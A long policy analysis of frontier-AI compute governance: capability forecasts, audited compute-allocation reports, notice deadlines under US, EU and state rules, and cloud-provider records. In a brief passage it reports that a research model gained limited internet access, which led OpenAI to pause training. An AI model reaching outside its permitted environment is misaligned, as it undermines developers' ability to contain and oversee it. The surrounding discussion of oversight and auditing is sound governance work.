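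Chan also suggests comparing the developer's accuracy with that of a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. This would directly test whether capability forecasts are worth requiring. If the developer did no better, its forecast would have added nothing to the compute plan. Chan acknowledges, though, that people may be unable to predict test results reliably, and that running more tests might be a better use of time.

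Underestimating a dangerous ability is usually worse than overestimating it, so a regulator may want to penalise underestimates more heavily. Chan warns that this would give developers an incentive to overestimate. If the regulator multiplied the Brier penalty by four whenever the ability appeared, a developer that believed the chance was 20% would minimise its expected penalty by reporting 50%. Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind a forecast as well as the number, and penalising developers that consistently overestimate.

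Dated internal documents would help a regulator detect dishonest forecasts. The regulator could compare the forecasts that managers used when they approved a training run with the ones the company filed. If managers told the board to expect a model that could hack at an expert level but told the regulator to expect a modest improvement, the regulator could find the contradiction before training started. However, it would need legal power to demand the documents, or an employee willing to report the discrepancy. The comparison also would not catch a forecast that was wrong but that everyone in the company believed.

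Depositing forecasts with a third party would prevent developers from rewriting them later. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) recorded 11 forecasts on 25 May 2026 about models expected over the next few months and promised to report every result, but acknowledged that the forecasts were not registered with an outside body. Such a promise is too weak for a company with money at stake, because the company could write several conflicting forecasts and publish only the one that came true.

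Some forecasts remain hard to score even after the model is finished. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities. If a model completes a task, it has the ability, but if it fails, better instructions or tools might have let it succeed. Tests can therefore disprove a forecast that a model will be unable to help design a virus, but they can't fully confirm it.

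Forecasts also cover only the abilities that forecasters thought to include. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, warns that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not seen in existing ones. None of these safeguards removes the basic difficulty with capability forecasts, which is that a regulator can examine the developer's reasoning and past scores before training, but not the finished model.

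## The case for disclosing how all of a company's compute is divided

A plan for one training run or a forecast about one model leaves out the experiments and inference that use the rest of a developer's chips. Some researchers therefore want companies to account for all of their compute. Anthropic published part of such an account on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow down together.

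### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic reported how much of its AI research its Claude models perform, how well it oversees the actions of AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The compute figures cover one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and that AI-driven research took about 12%, though press accounts disagree about what the 12% measures. Both are shares of research compute, so they exclude the chips that serve customers.

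Anthropic chose compute because it considers it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and thinks it could therefore help to enforce a slowdown (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). For example, the company discussed reserving some compute for safety work or limiting the share available to AI research agents.

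Safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so its 6% share of compute is a poor measure of the total effort, as Anthropic points out in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Fifty researchers reading transcripts, for example, would add very little to that share.

A share can also fall while the amount behind it rises. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is quadrupling each year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, if research kept a constant share of the spending, safety's share of research compute could drop from 6% to 3% over a year and the company would still spend twice as much on safety compute. A regulator needs the total as well to interpret the percentages.

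### Why the division matters

Researchers improve AI software by trying out ideas, and they need chips to run the trials. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process, taken from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

- L is research labour, whether human or AI.
- C is the compute used for R&D.

Suppose a company keeps the same staff and the same chips but raises the research share of its compute from 30% to 60%. C doubles, and software progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 37%. If the company used the reassigned chips for small experiments, its plans for large training runs would not change. The exponents are uncertain, but Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on this equation.

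That conclusion concerns a dispute over Anthropic's recent progress. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, had extensive access to the company and estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Accounting for those extra chips brings AI's share below half. If Tadepalli is right, limiting research compute would slow progress more than METR's estimate suggests. A regular record of research compute would give both sides a more reliable figure to use in their estimates.

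Training plans can also give false reassurance. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) considers a government that delays large training runs but not other research. Researchers would keep finding and saving up better methods, a build-up Lifland calls a *software overhang*. When the government approved a run, the developer could apply all of them at once. A regulator who read only the training plans would see little activity for a year, then a sudden jump.

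If a company discloses only that safety research's share of its compute has doubled, a government can't tell whether it has more time to prepare. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, new capabilities arrive later if the extra safety compute comes from capability research, but on the same dates as before if it comes from customers.

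Gan's results also suggest that taking the compute from customers early could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% under the model's baseline assumptions, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, but the comparison shows why a useful report has to include the chips that serve customers.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

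Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues, with only medium confidence, that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do prohibited work on unmonitored chips. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how the reports could work.

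The company would first log every job on its chips. Each entry would give the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also point to the code, the data and any further jobs those jobs started. Entries for inference would name the model, record whether the output is later used in training, and include transcripts unless the company has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

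Because a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one, the company would convert all the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. An H100's peak speed at 16 bits is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a GB200's is roughly 2.5 times that, so one GB200-hour would count as roughly 2.5 H100-hours. Dean and Larsen's mock-up of a log includes a training job of 96,000 GB200-hours, which would become 240,000 H100-hours.

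Converting hours on different chips to a common unit can change the shares as well as the total. If a company does research on one type of chip and serves customers on another, for a million hours each, research takes 50% of the compute when the hours count equally and 67% when an hour on the research chip counts double. Peak speed is an obvious basis for the conversion ratio, but it may understate how well a chip that moves data quickly serves customers. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use.

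Next the company would classify the jobs, using a mixture of AI and human judgment. The central category is *capabilities* compute, which covers any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, and the internal inference that supports this work. The company would also estimate its idle compute, including spare chips, capacity lost to breakdowns, and new racks not yet in service. Counting idle compute makes the categories add up to the company's total, so an auditor can notice if some is missing.

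Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented sets of shares. They do not describe any real company.

| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With compute moved away from capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
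| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%.

The company would publish the share of its compute that went to each category, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute were in the wrong category, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only a fiftieth were, the chance would be 45%, although repeated samples would raise it, and somebody would still have to recognise the mistake from the project's description.

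Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports in documents where false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53, then moving the reports to financial disclosures, which carry real liability. That might also lead boards to check the figures more carefully.

Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see went to the stated uses and that the company has no other compute. Cloud providers' records can help the auditor find unreported compute, but they are much less useful for checking whether a job was safety research.

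Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to mislead the auditor. When they reposted the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, they said they were not very confident in any given detail.

Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. If it means six percentage points of a company's total compute, it would hardly matter to a reader who wanted to know whether capabilities work took a third or two thirds. But Larsen and Dean also discuss a cap of 15%, which they roughly estimate would add a year before an *intelligence explosion*, a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. A company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allowed. In Tadepalli's model, that would make software progress about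 16% faster.

### From a report to a budget

All of these reports describe compute that a company has already used. A government that wants advance notice could ask for a budget in the same categories, covering the next two or four quarters. Companies already plan the total that such a budget would divide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

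For each quarter, the company would state the average capacity it expects to have and how much of it will go to each category. It would list the large training runs within capabilities R&D, with their start dates. It would also set the conversion ratios and definitions in advance, since changing them later could make a missed budget look accurate. The auditor would compare the budget with the outcome.

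The following example is invented. A company expected to have chips equivalent to two million H100s in one quarter, but a delivery arrived late, so it had only 1.6 million.

| Use of compute | Budget, in H100-equivalents | Audited outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 1,000,000 (50%) | 960,000 (60%) |
| Customers and misuse classifiers | 760,000 (38%) | 480,000 (30%) |
| Other R&D, including safety | 120,000 (6%) | 80,000 (5%) |
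| Idle | 120,000 (6%) | 80,000 (5%) |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 1,600,000 |

The capabilities share rose by ten points even though the company used slightly less compute for capabilities than it had planned. Safety and other non-capabilities research got a third fewer chips than planned, though its share fell by only one point. The late delivery explains the smaller total, but a regulator could still ask managers why they protected one category and cut another.

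A budget by category is harder to check in advance than a plan for the total. A regulator can check the total against contracts with compute providers before the quarter begins, but no outsider has a record of how the company intends to divide it, and managers can reassign chips in a day. Audited reports every two weeks would reduce the problem. The regulator would receive about six a quarter and could see the company depart from its budget while a large training run was still under way. It could require an explanation whenever a category moved by more than, say, five percentage points.

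As with compute plans, honest companies would often miss their budgets, for instance because a product was more popular than expected. One miss would mean little, but a company that exceeded its compute budget for capabilities four quarters in a row would be either forecasting badly or not being candid.

### Companies or models as the target of regulation

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules for frontier AI should apply to the companies that develop it instead of to individual models. Allocation reports fit that approach, because a company has one compute budget however many models it trains.

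A rule based on each model's training compute can miss a lot of activity. A developer could train ten models with 9×10²⁴ FLOP each and stay below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, while using 9×10²⁵ in total. It could also run experiments for a year without finishing a model. A rule that applied to every company above a set level of annual research spending would cover both cases. That rule would miss a small company that found a very efficient method, and it might burden a large one that spends heavily on AI for other purposes, so a government might keep a model threshold alongside it.

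DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports on another proposal, an October 2026 framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would have firms disclose AI's role in developing new models. This disclosure would help a government estimate L in Tadepalli's equation, because AI systems now supply part of the research labour. An allocation report would supply C. A government that had only one of these figures could miss an acceleration caused by a change in the other.

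Anthropic's September figures show what a disclosure about AI's role might contain. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records, grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, and rated Claude's part in them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but was not fully autonomous in any of it. Claude investigated how the tasks were done and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so an outside auditor would probably want to redo some of the ratings by hand.

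The answer also depends on the unit of measurement. If EconoTimes's 12% figure is right, AI-driven research used about an eighth of Anthropic's research compute in July, while Claude led about a quarter of its research work in August. A few large training jobs directed by people can use more chips than thousands of small tasks led by Claude.

### Categories, boundaries and access

The hardest part of an allocation report is deciding what counts as capabilities work. A tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning can help safety researchers detect deception and help other researchers train a model that is better at math. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to track exactly which work improves capabilities. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply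 the same way and that still works if companies adjust or relabel their activities.

Their solution is to count work as capabilities when in doubt and to ignore activities that use little compute. They note that counting everything as capabilities would be simpler still, but would give a company no credit for moving chips to safety research or to serving customers. Their cautious definition has a milder form of the same problem. Under a cap on capabilities compute, safety work that also improves models would compete with ordinary training for chips, and a company might drop that safety work.

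Companies will also define safety work differently unless somebody imposes a common definition. Dean and Larsen would count research that serves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work. If Anthropic counted some of that research as safety work, its 6% would be lower under their rules. A rival that reported 10% under a looser definition could be doing less safety work than Anthropic.

It can be unclear even which chips a company should count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on hardware that OpenAI does not control, and Epoch AI estimates that counting that compute would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%. A company might use 60% of its own compute for research and 40% for customers. If it also counted hosted inference equal to a quarter of its total, its research share would fall to 48% even though its research had not changed.

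A rule also has to specify whether companies such as Google and Meta report on their AI laboratories or on everything they own. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves Google's own Gemini models as well as outside customers' work. Meta's chips also run the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute each laboratory uses for research and inference, whoever owns it. That seems the better basis for comparing laboratories, but a report on the whole company would make it easier to notice if chips moved from advertising to AI research.

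Once a company has promised to keep a category of compute small, its staff have a reason to put every doubtful case in another category, so they can misclassify compute without lying. Dean and Larsen also acknowledge that executives could deceive the auditor, or that employees could mislead the executives. They recommend that companies explicitly deny the kinds of misreporting that worry them most, so that such misreporting would require a clearly false statement. This would help more with deliberate deception than with wishful labelling.

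To catch either, auditors would need to see research code and internal records, and would often need to talk to the staff who ran the jobs. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. An auditor who worked for several competing developers would pose the same security problem as a regulator that collected all their compute plans.

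The public might see little of what such auditors found. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers could not judge whether METR had chosen the right one.

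Redaction should be less of a problem for an allocation audit, because a company can publish the share of its compute that went to capabilities work without revealing what the work was. The sample of 30 project descriptions is more likely to be redacted, since a developer could reasonably object that some of them would give its competitors ideas. Without the descriptions, though, outsiders would have to trust the auditor's view of which projects were really about safety.

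## How far ahead a compute plan is known, and what rules have asked for

A compute plan gives a government early warning only if the developer settles it well before training starts and then follows it. A US reporting rule proposed in 2024 covered runs planned up to six months ahead, while the EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to report after learning that a model will pass the threshold. How much notice a developer can honestly give depends on when it makes the decisions that determine the size of a run.

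### What a developer knows at each stage

Erben and colleagues' *Training Compute Thresholds* divides the development of a model into six points at which the developer learns more about its compute.

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate number of parameters, the most compute it could have | Very uncertain |
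| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data, first training plan | Compute estimate still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Method may still change |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips committed to the run | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
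| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Much of the money already committed |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months later | Final compute | Too late to prevent anything |

Under the plan described earlier, for 100,000 accelerators and 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP, the developer might sign a contract for the chips nine months before training. It then knows its maximum capacity but may not have decided whether to train one large model or two smaller ones. Two months before training, it has rough figures for parameters and data, and multiplying them gives a first estimate of the run's compute. In the scaling experiments, researchers train small models to find the best design, and they also learn their utilisation, or how close to peak speed their software runs. If the experiments narrow the expected utilisation from 20–60% to 38–42%, the estimate for the run narrows from a threefold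 range to one of about 10%.

Erben and colleagues recommend that a developer notify the regulator when it commits resources to pre-training. By then the developer can estimate its compute with high confidence but has not yet spent most of the money. Earlier notification would give the regulator more time but a less accurate estimate.

Erben and colleagues are less clear about how much time this leaves. Their table gives days to two weeks, the text of their summary gives one to three weeks, and their boxed recommendation gives three to four weeks, counted from the final decisions on how to allocate compute. On the table's timeline, three to four weeks before training falls during the scaling experiments, when the method may still change. They say the timings are approximate and vary considerably between companies, and that much of their guidance draws on limited data and informal conversations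 with employees. It would be unwise to write any of the three figures into law as if it were a measurement.

A notice at this stage could still give the number and type of chips for each training phase, the expected utilisation, the number format, the shortest and longest plausible duration, and the expected completion date, all of which the developer would know. It could also explain how the developer reached its estimate. A regulator would then have nearly all the inputs it needs to repeat the calculation.

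The six points assume that a run has a clear beginning. Some developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating one model instead of committing to a single large run. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer should give notice when it commits to a training programme it expects will pass the threshold within a set period. If one company builds on another's model, Erben and colleagues would also count the compute used to train the original, and would expect notice once the combined total is reasonably certain to pass the threshold.

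### The US order and the rule that Commerce never finished

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, EO 14110, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, *dual-use foundation models*. These are broadly capable models that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The reporting duty covered "ongoing or planned activities" related to training, and it applied to training above 10²⁶ operations until Commerce set its own criteria. As *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out, no known model had exceeded that threshold by early 2025, so a duty limited to finished models would have produced no reports.

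Commerce surveyed companies in January 2024 and proposed a permanent system that September. Under the proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024), a US company would have to notify the department every quarter if it planned, within the next six months, to do either of two things:

- conduct a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations; or
- acquire or build a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second.

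A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 40,000 GB200 chips at 16 bits, would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation. Clusters also take longer to arrange than training runs, so Commerce would often have heard about the hardware before the developer knew what it would train.

The notice would have been an email identifying the planned activities. Commerce would then have sent the company questions about its training plans, security, control of the finished model's parameters and safety test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to say so for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. Commerce expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330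 hours each, a small expense compared with the cost of the training runs.

The department wanted this information partly to learn about capabilities. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the official in charge of export administration described the rule as a way to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier. Compute determined who had to report, and the department was supposed to learn what the models could do from the answers to its follow-up questions.

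The proposal required a company to report what it "plans" but did not define how firm an intention had to be to count. Managers who had rented the chips and were still testing designs could reasonably have reported a plan or not.

In November 2024 the policy database AGORA still listed the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the rule was unlikely to face a court challenge and would survive unless the next administration scrapped it. President Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, and three days later he ordered agencies to revise or rescind policies based on it, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Commerce never issued a final rule, so the quarterly reporting system never operated, and the January 2024 survey is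 the only mandatory collection carried out under EO 14110. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry, so a later administration could try again without a new AI law as long as that act stays in force.

### The EU's two-week deadline

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, now in force, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or after it "becomes known" that it will. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold is as capable as the most advanced models, and this presumption gives the developer further duties, such as testing and incident reporting.

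The deadline starts when a developer knows that a model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so a company that waits until training reaches that number has misread the law. According to the Act's preamble, training takes considerable planning and companies allocate compute in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission goes further and expects developers to estimate their compute before a large pre-training run begins.

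Even so, a developer that takes the full two weeks can end up notifying the Commission after training has started. If it learns only three days before the start that a run will cross the threshold, its notice arrives on the eleventh day of the run. At the pace of the example plan, the run will by then have used 9.5×10²⁵ FLOP, more than nine times the threshold. If the developer knows four weeks ahead, the notice arrives two weeks before the start. Whether the EU learns of a run before or after it begins therefore depends on which of the lead times given by Erben and colleagues applies.

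Erben and colleagues probably underestimate how early the largest developers know that a run will pass the threshold. The example run passes 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours. Its developer may not know two months ahead whether it will use 4×10²⁶ or 13×10²⁶ FLOP, but either figure is at least 40 times the threshold. That uncertainty is a reason to postpone reporting an exact total, but a poor reason to postpone saying that the run will pass the threshold. The developer could reply that it has not yet decided to train any particular model, but that becomes hard to defend once it has an architecture, a dataset and a start date.

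Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the Commission might otherwise receive more notices than it can use. Their projections of how many models would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by August 2026 span an extremely wide range, with an upper end of about 2,000. They also recommend that regulators publish the range in which future thresholds are likely to fall, so that a rule change does not surprise a developer partway through a six-month training run.

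A developer whose model passes the threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. This is difficult to show before the model exists, but Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer could point to similar existing models. Developers of all general-purpose models must also keep records of the compute, time and energy used in past training, and give them to the authorities on request.

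Outsiders can't easily tell how early developers notify the Commission in practice, because developers send their notices in confidence. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but such a list does not show when each developer first reported its plans. The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, so a developer might argue that it owes no notice for a model it intends to use only in its own research.

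### State laws, the White House accord and a treaty proposal

California's SB 53 includes intended compute in its definition of who must comply. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model for which it "has used, or intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. One day into the example run, the developer has used less than a tenth of that, but the law already applies because it intends to use more than the threshold. A developer that has rented the chips but not started training is not covered, unless an earlier model already qualifies it.

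The law does not require a developer to disclose its compute figure to anyone. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A developer's compute plan therefore determines whether it has these duties, but the state never receives the plan and would have to investigate to find out that a company had wrongly treated itself as exempt. Based on Sam McCandlish's account of Anthropic's training compute, most of the Claude models released in 2026 do not count as frontier models under the law's definition.

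*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the logic of SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check it. The paper notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute. Lawmakers later brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act does not ask developers to file a compute plan either.

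At the federal level, voluntary agreements have replaced the reporting order. In early August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly finished a framework for "covered frontier models", but it has not published the text. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes these as models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) mentions a reported 30-day review of the models that companies submit. Because a company can submit a model only after training it, the framework gives the government a month's notice of a release but no advance notice of the training run.

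On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding.

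The commitments had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the reported commitments concerns compute, but auditors who already check controls during training could also compare a run's planned compute with its logs if this were added to their instructions.

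The strictest approach is a proposed treaty, drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would ban the largest training runs. Governments would have to report smaller runs above a second threshold to an international body before the runs began, and inspectors would have to approve them. The body could order a pause if monitoring found worrying capabilities. An inaccurate plan would matter more under such a treaty than under a notice rule, because inspectors would have approved a different run from the one the developer was conducting.

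An invented case shows how much these designs differ. A developer commits chips to the example run on 20 October, starts it on 1 November and finishes it on 9 February.

| Rule | When the government hears of the run |
|---|---|
| Commerce's proposed rule | 15 July or 15 October if the developer already regarded the run as planned; otherwise 15 January |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | By 3 November, if the developer first knew on 20 October |
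| California's SB 53 | No notice of the run; a public report when the developer releases the model |
| White House accord | No notice |

Among the rules that require notice, the one with a six-month horizon has both the best and the worst result. A developer that planned early and interpreted the reporting requirement broadly would have given Commerce more than three months' warning. A developer that counted a training run as planned only once it had committed the chips would have missed the October date and reported in January, when training was three quarters done. A long horizon helps only if the rule also requires prompt notice of plans made between filing dates.

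### How well plans have held

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says frontier training now runs without live internet access.

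Interruptions of this length have a modest effect on compute. If the developer of the example run paused it for 11 days and then completed it, the total would be the same and the model would be finished 11 days late. If the developer kept the original end date, the total would fall from 8.6×10²⁶ to 7.7×10²⁶ FLOP, much less than the uncertainty about utilisation several months ahead. The change in how OpenAI trains its models may matter more for their capabilities and safety, but a FLOP count would not reflect it.

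A regulator relying on quarterly reports would have learned of both pauses only after they ended. The pauses began and ended between 15 July and 15 October, two of the filing dates in Commerce's proposal, so the regulator would have believed throughout September that training was going ahead as planned.

Pauses show only that plans can change. Measuring how accurate plans usually are requires a planned figure and an actual figure for the same run, and developers rarely publish either. Meta's paper on Llama 3, which Erben and colleagues cite as an example of the documentation a notice needs, comes closest to providing both. Meta budgeted 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP and estimated from scaling experiments that it should train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens. The model it trained had 405 billion parameters and used 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to almost exactly the budgeted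 compute, although Meta changed the mixture of training data during the run.

This is encouraging, but it is one run, and Meta described both the plan and the result afterwards. A company is more likely to publish such a paper about a run that went well. Runs that managers cut short, restarted or merged with another project leave no public record of their planned compute.

Compute plans made furthest ahead are probably the least reliable. A plan that relies on chips contracted for nine months ahead depends on deliveries and construction, which often run late, and on research results that nobody has yet. Once managers have committed a working cluster to a tested design, the planned compute is less likely to change, though a technical failure, a safety problem or a decision to train for longer could still change it.

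### A realistic notice period

A regulator can expect an accurate compute figure for a particular run no more than about two to four weeks before it starts. Two weeks fits the longest lead time for committed resources in Erben and colleagues' table, and four weeks fits their recommendation. If a rule demanded an exact number six months ahead, the developer would have to make up much of it.

A developer could reasonably give a rougher statement six months ahead. It would know its likely capacity and whether it expects to train a large model, so it could report, for example, that it will have up to 100,000 GB200s from November and expects one run of between 3×10²⁶ and 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP. From that range, a government could infer that a run using more than ten times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B was probably coming in the winter, unless the run was at the very bottom of the range. The developer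 would give the precise notice when it committed the chips.

Whether a few weeks' notice is enough depends on what the government wants to do with it. Erben and colleagues observe that a regulator needing four weeks to set up its tests must hear at least four weeks before the model is complete. A run usually takes two to six months, so even notice on the first day leaves enough time for that. A government that wants the power to object to a run needs to hear before the run starts, and two weeks is very little time to examine a plan, consult experts and make a decision that could cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars. The government would have to do most of that work from the rougher six-month statement.

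Either notice can become misleading after the developer files it. If the developer of the example run likes the early results and extends training from 100 days to 200, the run's compute doubles to 1.7×10²⁷ FLOP, even though the notice was honest when filed. Erben and colleagues recommend further submissions when training ends and when the model is final, but these would reveal the extension months after managers decided on it.

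A duty to update would close this gap if the deadline ran from the decision rather than from the end of the quarter. A regulator could require an amended notice within three days of a decision to stop a run, add a cluster, move the start or finish by more than two weeks, or change the expected total compute by more than 30%. The 30% threshold matches the accuracy the Commission already expects of compute estimates, so developers would not have to report changes too small to measure. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report its September pause by the 23rd, eight days before the pause ended.

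One-sided penalties would distort the figures in compute plans, as they would in capability forecasts. A developer that could be fined only for exceeding its plan would report the largest total it thought possible. It would be better to penalise late or missing updates but not honest changes. A regulator could detect late or missing updates by comparing the date of any amended notice with the date of the internal message that ordered the change.

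Updates would also provide the missing evidence on how accurate compute plans are. If five leading developers each start two or three large runs a year, a regulator would have records of about a dozen runs after the first year, each with an early range, a figure at commitment, any amendments and a final total. It could then work out how far plans made six months ahead and two weeks ahead usually differ from the final total, and which companies' plans deserve more doubt.

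## Checking a plan against cloud-provider and chip-shipment records

A developer that rents its chips can't hide a large training run from its compute provider, because the provider has to reserve the hardware. Drawing on interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers, Heim and colleagues found that providers collect a lot of information about their customers for billing and maintenance without reading their code.

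| Record | When it exists | What it can show about a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or reservation | Before the run | Number and type of chips, dates, most operations possible |
| Network layout the customer ordered | Before the run | Whether the chips could work together on one model |
| Customer's identity and stated purpose | Before the run, if the provider asks | Which accounts belong to the developer, and whether it told the provider and the regulator the same thing |
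| Chip-hours and bills | During the run | How long the customer had each chip |
| Power use and traffic between machines | During the run | Whether the work looks like training |
| Chip and memory utilisation | During the run, at some providers | Roughly how many operations the chips performed |
| Code, data and training settings | Providers do not collect them | Nothing |

Only the contract, the network order and the customer's own statements can be used to check a plan before training starts. The other records show whether the developer is following the plan, so they are useful mainly for enforcing a duty to update it.

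Customers can influence some of these records more easily than others. They can give a false name or address, or alter a workload so that its power use and network traffic look different, though altering a workload usually slows it down. The billing record is very hard for customers to alter because the provider creates it.

Cloud customers can reserve machines for days to months, or rent them *on demand* for hours or even seconds. A developer that wants 100,000 linked accelerators for 100 days will almost certainly have to reserve them, since no provider is likely to have that many idle. It could rent chips on demand for small experiments, but those rentals would leave no record in advance. Contracts are therefore a better check on a planned training run than on the rest of a company's research.

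The network order gives some evidence of what the chips are for. Heim and colleagues think a customer who asks for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast shared network is much more likely than others to be planning large-scale training. If a developer placed such an order after telling the regulator that it needed the chips only to serve its own customers, the regulator would have good reason to ask why.

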